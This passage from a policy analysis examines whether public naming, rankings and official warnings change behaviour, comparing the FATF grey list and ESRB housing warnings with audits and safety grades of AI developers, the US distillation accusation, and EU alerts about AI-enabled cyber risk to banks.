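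### Causes or companions of success

The table's four cases are too few to prove that these features make public criticism work, because five features that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways. The grey list has all five, so its success could be due to any of them or to several together. It also has advantages that are not in the table. The world's largest economies support FATF, and FATF mostly asks for laws that, unlike mortgage limits, few voters will notice.

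Researchers are more likely to study lists and rankings that have become famous. Doshi and colleagues found that Doing Business dominated the market for measures of the business climate. Some of its rivals also graded named countries every year but attracted far less attention. Naming countries and assessing them repeatedly is therefore not enough by itself, and comparing only well-known cases will make this approach look more powerful than it is.

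Evidence from within each case is more useful because it holds more of these differences constant. It is strongest on the effect of private costs. Countries that depended more on cross-border banking responded faster to the same FATF list, and the ranking affected investors' opinions in an experiment. Together, these results make it likely that private costs add to the pressure on a government, though neither shows that such costs are necessary.

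There is weaker evidence that a stated fix and repeated assessment help. The ESRB's recommendations include both, and Austria introduced binding mortgage limits soon after receiving one, which it had not done after an earlier warning. But recommendations tend to come later, when the ESRB is more worried and the government may be too, and France introduced binding limits without a recommendation.

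There is almost no evidence on whether a visible way off the list has an effect of its own. If it does, we would expect governments to work faster when they are close to removal than when they have just as much left to do but no prospect of leaving soon. FATF's records of each country's progress might allow that comparison. The ESRB could also test the idea with little effort by stating in each housing warning what would lead it to withdraw the warning, though with so few countries it would take many years to learn whether this made a difference.

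## Public naming of AI developers and what they changed

An AI developer that faces public criticism can respond by publishing more about its products or by changing them. A safety document may take a few employees several weeks. Retraining a model, delaying a release or withdrawing a product costs far more and may lose the company customers to rivals. A new document is therefore weak evidence that criticism changed how a company behaves, and a changed product is much better evidence.

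### Companies that an audit named, and companies it did not

The study closest to a natural experiment concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published Gender Shades, an audit of products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. They tested the products on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products rarely misclassified lighter-skinned men, but they misclassified 21% to 35% of the darker-skinned women.

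*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the same three companies on the same photographs in August 2018. It also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error for everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
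| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions of their products within seven months of the audit. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower.

The main weakness is that nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Their average error for darker-skinned women in 2018 was 27%, close to the 30% that the named companies had averaged a year earlier. We would expect this if naming made the difference, but Amazon and Kairos might also have started at 45% and improved almost as fast. With only five companies, one result can also change the overall finding. IBM had been named, yet its error rate in 2018 was closer to that of Kairos than to Microsoft's.

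Other explanations are possible. Face analysis was improving quickly in those years, and the named companies may already have been working on new versions. The auditors also gave the companies their results before publication, so private criticism might have been enough to prompt the changes.

The companies may also have improved mainly on the task that was audited. *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit, found that Microsoft and Amazon had their smallest gaps between groups of people in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly criticised them. *Saving Face* suggested that audits might lead companies to fix only the tasks that audits cover. The Doing Business ranking gave governments a similar incentive to focus on what it measured.

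The same audit also adds to the evidence that naming works. Amazon, previously one of the unnamed companies, released an updated product after Raji and Buolamwini published the audit's results. The timing of all these updates is probably not a coincidence, although software companies update their products often.

Larger changes came later and are harder to attribute to the audits. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling theirs to American police. These decisions came more than two years after the first audit and during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one of several causes. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature.

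Twitter also largely removed a feature after criticism. It had used an algorithm to crop pictures for previews, and both outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that the algorithm favoured white faces. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), Twitter admitted the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most previews. Twitter probably lost little by the change, because it could show the whole picture instead.

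In all these cases, the critics had found a narrow, measurable defect that the company could fix or remove without giving up its main business. Critics of the most capable AI models usually ask for larger changes.

### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Researchers at Stanford and other universities award up to 100 points, one for each kind of information a company discloses, such as how much energy it used to train its model. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in the third round.

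The researchers changed their method in 2024, and in 2025 they changed both the companies and the questions, so the results don't show that publicity worked for seven months and then wore off.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index counted only public information in 2023. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of this was valuable, including how much computing power several companies had used for training. Other disclosures took very little effort, such as several companies' clarification that they had used no human labour to create their training data.

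Six companies appeared in all three rounds.

| Score out of 100 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

These six developers kept a little of their gain, but most of it came from AI21 Labs and Amazon, which had started near the bottom. Meta and OpenAI led the six in 2023 and were the last two in 2025.

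The drop in the overall average overstates how much individual companies' scores fell. The average for the nine companies that took part in both 2024 and 2025 fell by about 6 points, from 55 to 49. The other 11 points of the overall drop came from changes in which companies were scored. Five companies with an average of 63 left the index, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined with an average of about 22.

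The 2025 round added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and these harder questions may explain some of the remaining 6 points. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The scores also partly measure cooperation. Six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not prepare their own reports in 2025, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher. Mistral lost 37 points between the two rounds, and it's hard to know how much of the drop came from new secrecy and how much from its decision not to prepare a report.

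The index seems to put more pressure on companies at the bottom than on those in the middle. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers may ask for the kind of information the index covers before they buy. If so, the pressure comes from the customers, and the index only makes companies easier to compare.

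An index can also influence the law. Wan and colleagues write that policymakers used the 2023 edition when drafting the transparency requirements of the EU AI Act. That is the researchers' own account of their influence, and the EU would probably have required some transparency anyway. But a list of 100 specific disclosures is useful to people drafting a law, even if the scores don't embarrass any company.

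### Grades for safety

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on safety. *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the purpose of the first edition "is not to shame anybody". Shaming is still one way a published F might influence a company. The table shows the overall grades up to the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

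| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

The index converts grades to points, with 2.0 for a C and 1.0 for a D. The average for the six companies graded in every round rose from 1.05 to 1.33 and then 1.60, then fell to 1.38. Companies' scores on the transparency index also rose after its first publication and later lost part of the gain.

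Small changes in these grades mean little. In July 2026 OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, while Meta's 1.32 was just enough for a D+. Seven experts each chose their own weights, so a slightly more generous or stricter reviewer could have changed either grade. xAI's fall is too large to explain this way. The 2026 edition also added two indicators, on harm from companies' products and on military use, but the institute kept the other 35, so the new ones are unlikely to explain most of the movement.

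Companies can also raise their grades without making a model safer. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company answers the institute's own survey, and another is whether it endorsed a public statement about superintelligence in October 2025. The top three companies all earned a B− or better for sharing information but a D+ or worse for their plans to prevent an AI catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe may be harder than sharing information, but a better grade there would also require the most from a company.

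### Missing documents and weakened promises

Individual cases have clearer dates than the rankings. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and other developers promised to explain publicly how they would assess and limit severe risks from their models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limitations. In early April, journalists and policy researchers accused it of breaking its promises. Google replied that the release was experimental and that the documentation would come with the general release. It published a short model card on 16 April, about two months before the general release in June. The criticism probably led Google to publish the card earlier than planned. But Google kept the model available without a card until then, and critics complained that the card contained little about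 dangerous capabilities.

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and said that it would finish the document within three months. In May the Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the deadline had passed. xAI published the final version on 20 August, more than three months late, having released its Grok 4 model in July. Even then, the framework appears to have had little influence on releases. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting xAI's danger thresholds to its decisions about releasing models.

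Sometimes the grades change nothing. The institute graded Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in December 2025, and none of them had published a safety framework by 3 June 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Z.ai had received poor grades since 2024 and had even answered the institute's survey. The reviewers criticised all three companies for leaving safety largely to the Chinese authorities. A company that does this has little reason to fear a bad grade from an American nonprofit unless its regulator or customers start to care about the grade.

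Criticism has been least effective at holding companies to their most expensive promise. Some had pledged to pause, even alone, if their models came too close to specified dangers. By July 2026, according to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges, and some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting alternative.

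During the same period, these four companies published or updated longer safety frameworks, even though they were promising less. The institute links the new text to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU, which explain it better than the institute's grades do. Anthropic kept its C+ throughout, which shows that a grade based on many indicators can stay the same when a company gives up one important commitment.

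In the companies' defence, a developer that pauses alone may lose customers to less careful rivals, as a bank does when it alone tightens its mortgage terms, and an honest weak promise may be better than a strong one that nobody would keep. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind each said they would support a slowdown if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, but none offered to go first. Public criticism of one company does not solve that problem, because it gives the company no assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

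### The US accusation against six Chinese developers

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. The agencies acknowledged that the technique is legitimate, but accused the six companies of using it on an industrial scale and against the American developers' terms of use, with intermediaries hiding where the requests came from.

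The agencies made unusually detailed claims. They listed the models each company had supposedly copied from and alleged, for example, that Moonshot had used large amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. They also wrote that the Chinese government probably knew.

These are one government's allegations against its rivals' companies, not the findings of a court or a neutral investigator. At least one passage gets its dates wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, and R1 had come out in early 2025, as the agencies noted. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error does not show that the wider accusation is false, but a neutral investigator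 would have to resolve it.

The agencies also claimed that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. This is much harder to establish than the fact that distillation happened. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's separate figures measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reported that researchers had already objected in July that American officials had offered no evidence for similar claims about Kimi K3.

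There is better evidence for the general claim that Chinese developers use American models' outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that developers were doing this in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Such documents can confirm that the practice is common, but they don't confirm every claim about the six companies.

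### What followed the accusation

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry rejected the claims on 9 September. In a statement carried by Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called them groundless, described distillation as common practice and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. None of the six developers is known to have promised to change how it trains its models.

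The accusation had some of the features that seem to make the money-laundering grey list effective, such as named targets. But the accused companies had no agreed way to clear their names, and their own government took their side. Some banks in grey-listed countries lobbied for stricter rules, but a Chinese AI company has less reason to do so when the accuser is a rival country that also restricts its chip supply.

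On 8 September, the date of the advisory, shares in Z.ai fell by more than 10% in Hong Kong and those in MiniMax by more than 5% (Du, 2026, *港股齐跌，恒生科技跌超1.6%*). But the Hong Kong market closes at 4 a.m. Washington time, almost certainly before the agencies published the advisory, so the shared date is weak evidence that the advisory caused the falls.

On 9 September, the first full day on which investors could react, MiniMax fell by more than 3%, while Alibaba rose slightly and the Hang Seng Tech Index of technology shares fell by 0.76% (Du (2026), in *港股高开低走，科网股涨跌不一*). MiniMax fell by more than the index, but its shares had fallen further the day before without any advisory. Investors in Alibaba, a large company with many other businesses, do not appear to have been worried.

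Alibaba's shares had fallen in June, when the United States added the company to a formal blacklist over alleged military links (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba and WuXi AppTec decline in Hong Kong*). This is consistent with the evidence on banks, whose shares moved most when official naming had regulatory consequences. But investors were also worried about American interest rates that day, and two days are too few to measure the difference.

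The agencies had advised American developers to detect suspicious accounts, alter their answers to suspected copiers and share information. In October, Anthropic introduced new defences, including limits on users' ability to edit a conversation's history (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). This product change fits the agencies' advice, but Anthropic already had a strong commercial reason to protect its models. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), but both American companies had made similar accusations before the advisory.

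The US government was slower to penalize companies than to accuse them. In June it had held off adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. An interagency panel had approved the additions, but the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). By mid-October, five weeks after the advisory, the government had neither added the companies accused of distillation to the list nor issued a comprehensive policy on the practice.

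In November the Commerce Department restricted sales of American AI chips to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The advisory may have helped the political case for this rule. But the United States had been tightening its chip controls for years, and the rule limits access to computing power, not distillation.

The rule could still affect products, which the advisory has not yet done. Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A shortage of chips would then slow a named company's releases, whether or not the accusation against it was true.

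## Official expert alerts about AI in the European Union

The EU has two official ways to warn about the most capable AI models. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can publish a non-binding warning, as it did in July 2026, and a panel of scientists can send the European Commission a qualified alert under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. After an alert, the Commission can investigate the developer and may eventually fine it, although the public may never learn of the alert.

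### How AI shortens the time to repair software

Criminals often break into a bank's computers through a flaw in its software. Security researchers who find such a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the flaw. Banks test the fix, called a patch, before they install it, because a faulty patch can stop payments just as an attack can.

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) argued that AI is taking away the time this process needs. Experts used to spend days or weeks writing a program that exploits a flaw, but the newest models can write one in minutes or hours. Even a patch can help attackers, because they can work out the flaw from it. National Technology News' *ECB presses banks over AI-driven cybersecurity risks* reports that Frank Elderson, a senior ECB official, thought this might now take 30 minutes.

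AI also finds more software flaws. Suppose a bank can test and install 20 critical patches a week, and software makers go from releasing 15 a week to 50. The bank then falls behind by 30 a week, and after ten weeks it has 300 known flaws that attackers could use. It can catch up by testing less, but that makes an accidental failure more likely. The ESRB treats the problem as a systemic risk because banks share much of their software and many of their cloud providers, so attackers could use one flaw against many banks at once.

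The British government's AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. According to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a note that accompanied the warning, models released in late 2025 completed 34% of the attack on average. A few months later, the newest models could complete all of it on the same budget. The ESRB acknowledged having little data on real attacks, but such rapid improvement was a good reason to worry.

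The Board expected AI to strengthen banks' defences eventually. But it thought attackers would gain more over the next few years, because banks must test changes, wait for their suppliers and keep old systems running. Smaller banks, which have fewer specialists, would find it hardest to adapt.

### A request for access to the models

The warning went to all EU institutions and member states, but most of it is about what "relevant authorities" should do. The Board asked supervisors to give the danger proper priority and to make sure that banks' boards plan and pay for better defences. It wrote that an effective response must involve AI developers but asked nothing specific of them, though a financial watchdog could hardly have done otherwise. The warning therefore puts little pressure on the companies that decide what the models can do and who may use them.

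The Board's most pointed request was for European access to new models, which banks could use to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers find them. When the ESRB wrote its note, only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced models with these abilities, and both restricted them to selected organisations. Most of the first users were American. Institutions in some EU countries gained access later, but Anthropic then suspended access to its latest models for all customers, citing US export controls.

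The Board wanted "adequate and proportionate" access for the EU and its member states, but it set no deadline and did not say which authority should obtain it. No European authority could have secured this access alone while the US government controlled who could use the models. By contrast, a minister who receives a warning about housing can at least propose a mortgage limit to parliament.

### The ECB's letter and the banks' plans

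The most concrete step accompanying the warning was the ECB's letter asking banks for action plans. Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) reported that the letter went to all 110 banks the ECB directly supervises.

We can't count the ECB's letter as an effect of the warning, because each document cites the other. The Board adopted the warning on 25 June, but its text describes the request in the ECB's letter of 7 July as already made. Either the Board knew what the ECB was going to ask, or somebody updated the text before publication. In May, before the Board adopted the warning, Elderson was already urging banks to install patches faster. The warning may still have given the ECB's request more weight with banks.

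In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, told banks to install patches faster, improve their monitoring and check that their suppliers could cope (Buch, 2026). In the longer term, she wanted them to replace outdated technology and practise recovering from attacks. She based the request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding EU law on how financial firms manage technology risks. Supervisors would discuss each bank's plan with the bank and monitor its progress.

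The ECB also promised to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. It does not appear to have published them by early December, five weeks after the deadline. Even a full set of plans would prove little, because a bank can submit an excellent plan and carry it out badly.

To free up staff for this work, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on banks' technology risks from September 2026 to February 2027. This was a sensible concession, but it delayed data that could have shown whether banks were improving.

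In November, the ECB's regular review of banks found technology and cybersecurity deficiencies at 92% of them, and almost three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Much of the underlying information probably dates from before July, so the results are more useful as a baseline than as a test of the letter's effect. They also suggest that ignorance was not the main obstacle, since Buch's letter urged banks to fix weaknesses that inspectors had already pointed out. A bank that has been slow to act on its own supervisor's findings is unlikely to act faster because of a general warning to the whole EU.

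### What other authorities did

The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and securities markets, supported the warning in a press release, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). On 31 July they published a longer statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), which cites the warning and gives examples of how firms can prevent, detect and recover from attacks, such as scanning their systems continuously instead of once a year. But the ESAs stated that these examples created no new requirements.

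The ESAs also questioned technology companies that the financial system depends on, and used the answers to plan their inspections for 2027. This could matter more than the statement, because those companies can fix flaws that affect many banks at once. However, the ESAs had already used the answers by 31 July, within 24 days of the ESRB's warning, so they had probably begun the questioning before it was published. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the chair of the securities authority said in April that regulators needed more expertise to oversee these technology companies. She declined to comment on whether AI developers might join the 19 companies that the ESAs had named as critical the previous November.

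The Commission published a plan on cybersecurity and AI on 7 July, the same day as the warning. Officials could not have written the plan in a day, so it was not a response to the warning's publication. Because the Commission and the ESAs belong to the ESRB, their agreement with the warning is weak evidence that it persuaded anyone.

National authorities mostly passed the message on. Malta's financial regulator republished the ESRB's press release. Austria's regulator, the FMA, summarised the ECB's letter in *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). The governor of Finland's central bank endorsed the warning in a post on the bank's blog, *Working together against new AI-enhanced cyber threats* (Rehn, 2026), but he is also the ESRB's first vice-chair. None of the three appears to have announced a new national measure in response, though some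 may still be preparing one, since only five months had passed by December.

Authorities outside the EU, which the ESRB did not warn, also issued guidance on the same danger. Buch listed examples from Singapore, Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom in an annex to her letter. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury had issued a joint statement in May, before the ESRB adopted its warning. European supervisors would therefore probably have said much the same without the ESRB's warning. It could still have made them act sooner or more consistently, but nothing they have published so far shows this.

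AI-related cyber risk was prominent by the end of the year. ECB president Christine Lagarde called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate concern for global finance (EconoTimes, *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance*, 2026). The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) included a special feature on AI and cyberattacks, and the ESAs named emerging technologies among the main weaknesses of the EU's financial system (EBA, *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies*, 2026). But Lagarde also chairs the ESRB, so her concern may have helped cause the warning. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported that in early December authorities were still hearing calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action against large technology companies that patch their products poorly.

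### Developers and markets

Access to the models changed after July. In "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" (November 2026), Anthropic said that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to use Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards in those fields. This is more open than the suspension the ESRB described, but a bank that wants to test its own systems may not qualify as a cybersecurity organisation. American export policy probably influenced the terms far more than a European warning did, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is known to have changed its terms because of the ESRB.

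Nobody appears to have published evidence of a market reaction to the warning either. An event study would have to separate the warning's effect from the effects of the ECB's letter and the Commission's plan, which were published on the same day. Comparing the shares of smaller and larger banks would still be informative. In a hypothetical scenario in the ESRB's note, customers move their money from smaller banks to larger ones because they fear cyberattacks. If investors had learned about this danger from the warning, smaller banks' shares should have fallen relative to larger banks' shares on 7 July.

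### The qualified alert under the AI Act

The ESRB noted that the AI Act offers possible ways to address some of the ESRB's concerns. The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, for example to public health or safety, rather than danger to the financial system. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the Commission on these models and can send a qualified alert to its AI Office.

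The panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Most leading models are above this threshold, so an alert on the second ground matters mainly for smaller models that turn out to be unusually capable. For example, a developer might train one with relatively little computation by using the outputs of a stronger model.

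The Commission may then use the following powers.

| Power | What the Commission may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents about the model and how its developer tested it | It needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluate the model | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary | Documents are not enough, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
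| Classify the model | Place it under stricter duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks | The model is as capable or influential as others in that class |
| Require measures | Tell the developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | To order risk reduction, an evaluation must have raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Fine the developer | Charge up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

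A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million (3% of turnover). For one with a turnover of €100 million, 3% would be only €3 million, so the higher limit of €15 million would apply.

The Commission has been able to investigate these developers, order measures and impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's requirements, but newer models must meet them now.

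An alert does not oblige the Commission to do anything, and the Commission can use these powers without one. Like the ESRB, the panel therefore has to persuade an authority that may have political reasons to wait. The Commission might, for example, hesitate to fine an American developer during a trade dispute with the United States. An alert from independent scientists could make a fine easier to defend politically. The clearest sign that an alert had worked would be the Commission investigating a model it had previously examined and decided not to pursue.

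No qualified alert appears to have become public by early December 2026. One could exist without the public knowing, because the Act does not require anyone to publish an alert, and the panel and the Commission must protect confidential information. A private alert cannot embarrass a developer or give its customers a shared reason to leave. Customers would learn of it only if the Commission acted publicly, for instance by adding the model to its mandatory public list of models with systemic risk.

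### Finance and AI compared

The table compares the ESRB's housing warnings with its AI warning and with a qualified alert.

| Condition | Housing warning | ESRB warning on AI | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | One government | All EU institutions and member states | The Commission, about a particular model |
| Binding power behind it | Little over mortgage limits | Supervisors' power over financial firms, but not over AI developers | The Commission's power over the developer |
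| Measurable outcome | Mortgage rules, lending terms and household debt | None stated, though patching times could serve | Results of repeated tests on the model |
| Private actors who could impose costs | None shown | Banks, as customers of technology companies | Business customers, if they learn of it |
| Number of targets | 18 countries in three rounds | Many financial firms that use the same few suppliers | Usually one developer |
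| Speed of change | Years | Months | Months |

The ESRB's AI warning is public, but the authorities that receive it cannot order a developer to change a model. The Commission can give such an order after a qualified alert, though outsiders may not know that the alert was issued.

The ESRB's AI warning has one advantage over its housing warnings, because the Board promised to reassess the danger on a fixed schedule, every quarter. But it did not promise to report what each country or developer had done, so the reassessments may put little pressure on anyone.

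### Why alerts could work better in AI

A developer can act much faster than a government because it can restrict a model without a vote in parliament and doesn't answer to voters who want mortgages. Anthropic showed how quickly access can change when it cut off all customers to comply with American export controls. It was responding to a legal restriction rather than a warning, but a qualified alert can also lead to a binding order.

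Experts may also have more new information to give a regulator about AI than to give a central bank about its own housing market. Few European officials had used the models that worried the ESRB, and Elderson called their lack of access to Mythos "unfortunate". If warnings work by giving people new information, a panel that had tested a model could have more influence on the Commission than the ESRB has on a central bank.

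The panel could also find out whether an alert had worked sooner than bodies that warn about financial risk can, because house prices and household debt take years to respond to policy. Suppose the panel found that a model would help users attack payment systems in 40 of 100 tests, and the developer then released a new version. The panel could repeat the tests, or run similar ones that the developer had not seen, and learn within weeks whether the number had fallen. The companies in the Gender Shades audit reduced a defect of this kind within seven months.

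Quick results would also help the panel earn a reputation. Once it had issued several alerts, it could soon compare them with what evaluators found, whereas the ESRB may wait ten years to learn whether a housing market was dangerous.

Banks could add commercial pressure. Buch asked them to check whether their suppliers were ready to patch faster, and to write this into contracts where necessary. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) points out that DORA already specifies terms these contracts should contain. If the ESAs named an AI developer as a critical supplier, supervisors could, as a last resort, order banks to suspend use of its services. The developer would then have a reason to take warnings seriously even if they were addressed to others.

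Because there are only a few leading AI developers, one alert could also cover a large part of the problem. The ESRB had to send separate warnings to 18 governments, each of which controlled only its own mortgage market.

### Why they could work worse

The panel may know less about a model than its developer, which has the model itself, the test results and records of how people use it. Outsiders may have only limited access. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but it first needs to know what to ask for. A central bank, by contrast, can see a mortgage boom in data that banks must already report.

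The EU also has little power over the most important developers. Almost all are based in the United States or China, whose governments increasingly treat their models as a matter of national security. Most governments that received the ESRB's housing warnings had helped set it up and were represented on its Board by their central banks. An American developer has no such tie to the EU's scientific panel, and it could respond to strict demands by releasing its best models in Europe later or not at all.

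The Commission's strongest power is to take a model off the European market, which would make the ESRB's problem worse, because the ESRB wants European banks to have more access to the models. Banks in Frankfurt would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while attackers elsewhere could keep using the model against them. A mortgage limit has no equivalent weakness, because it reduces risky loans in the country that adopts it.

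Banks may not want to punish developers either. They need the best models for defence and have few suppliers, so a bank that cancelled its contract could become less safe. Foreign banks that avoid a grey-listed country, by contrast, can usually do business elsewhere.

Slowness may be the greatest problem. The ESRB's 67-day delay in publishing its 2016 housing warnings made little difference to a boom that lasted for years. If a developer replaces its model every six months, the same delay would take up more than a third of the model's time on the market. The ESRB published its AI warning much faster, but after a qualified alert the Commission may still have to request documents, evaluate the model and hear the developer's side before it can order a change. By then the developer may be selling a newer version.

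Some mistakes in AI would also be harder to correct. A government that ignored a housing warning could still introduce limits the following year and make new loans safer. If a developer published a dangerous model for anyone to download, or thieves stole it, a later order to withdraw the model would not remove the copies already made.

An alert that explained exactly how an AI model could break into payment systems would help criminals. A housing warning is also more convincing if it describes the weakness in detail, but borrowers can't do much harm with the information. In a cyberattack alert, the panel would have to keep the details from the public, including the customers and investors whose pressure might otherwise have led the developer to act.
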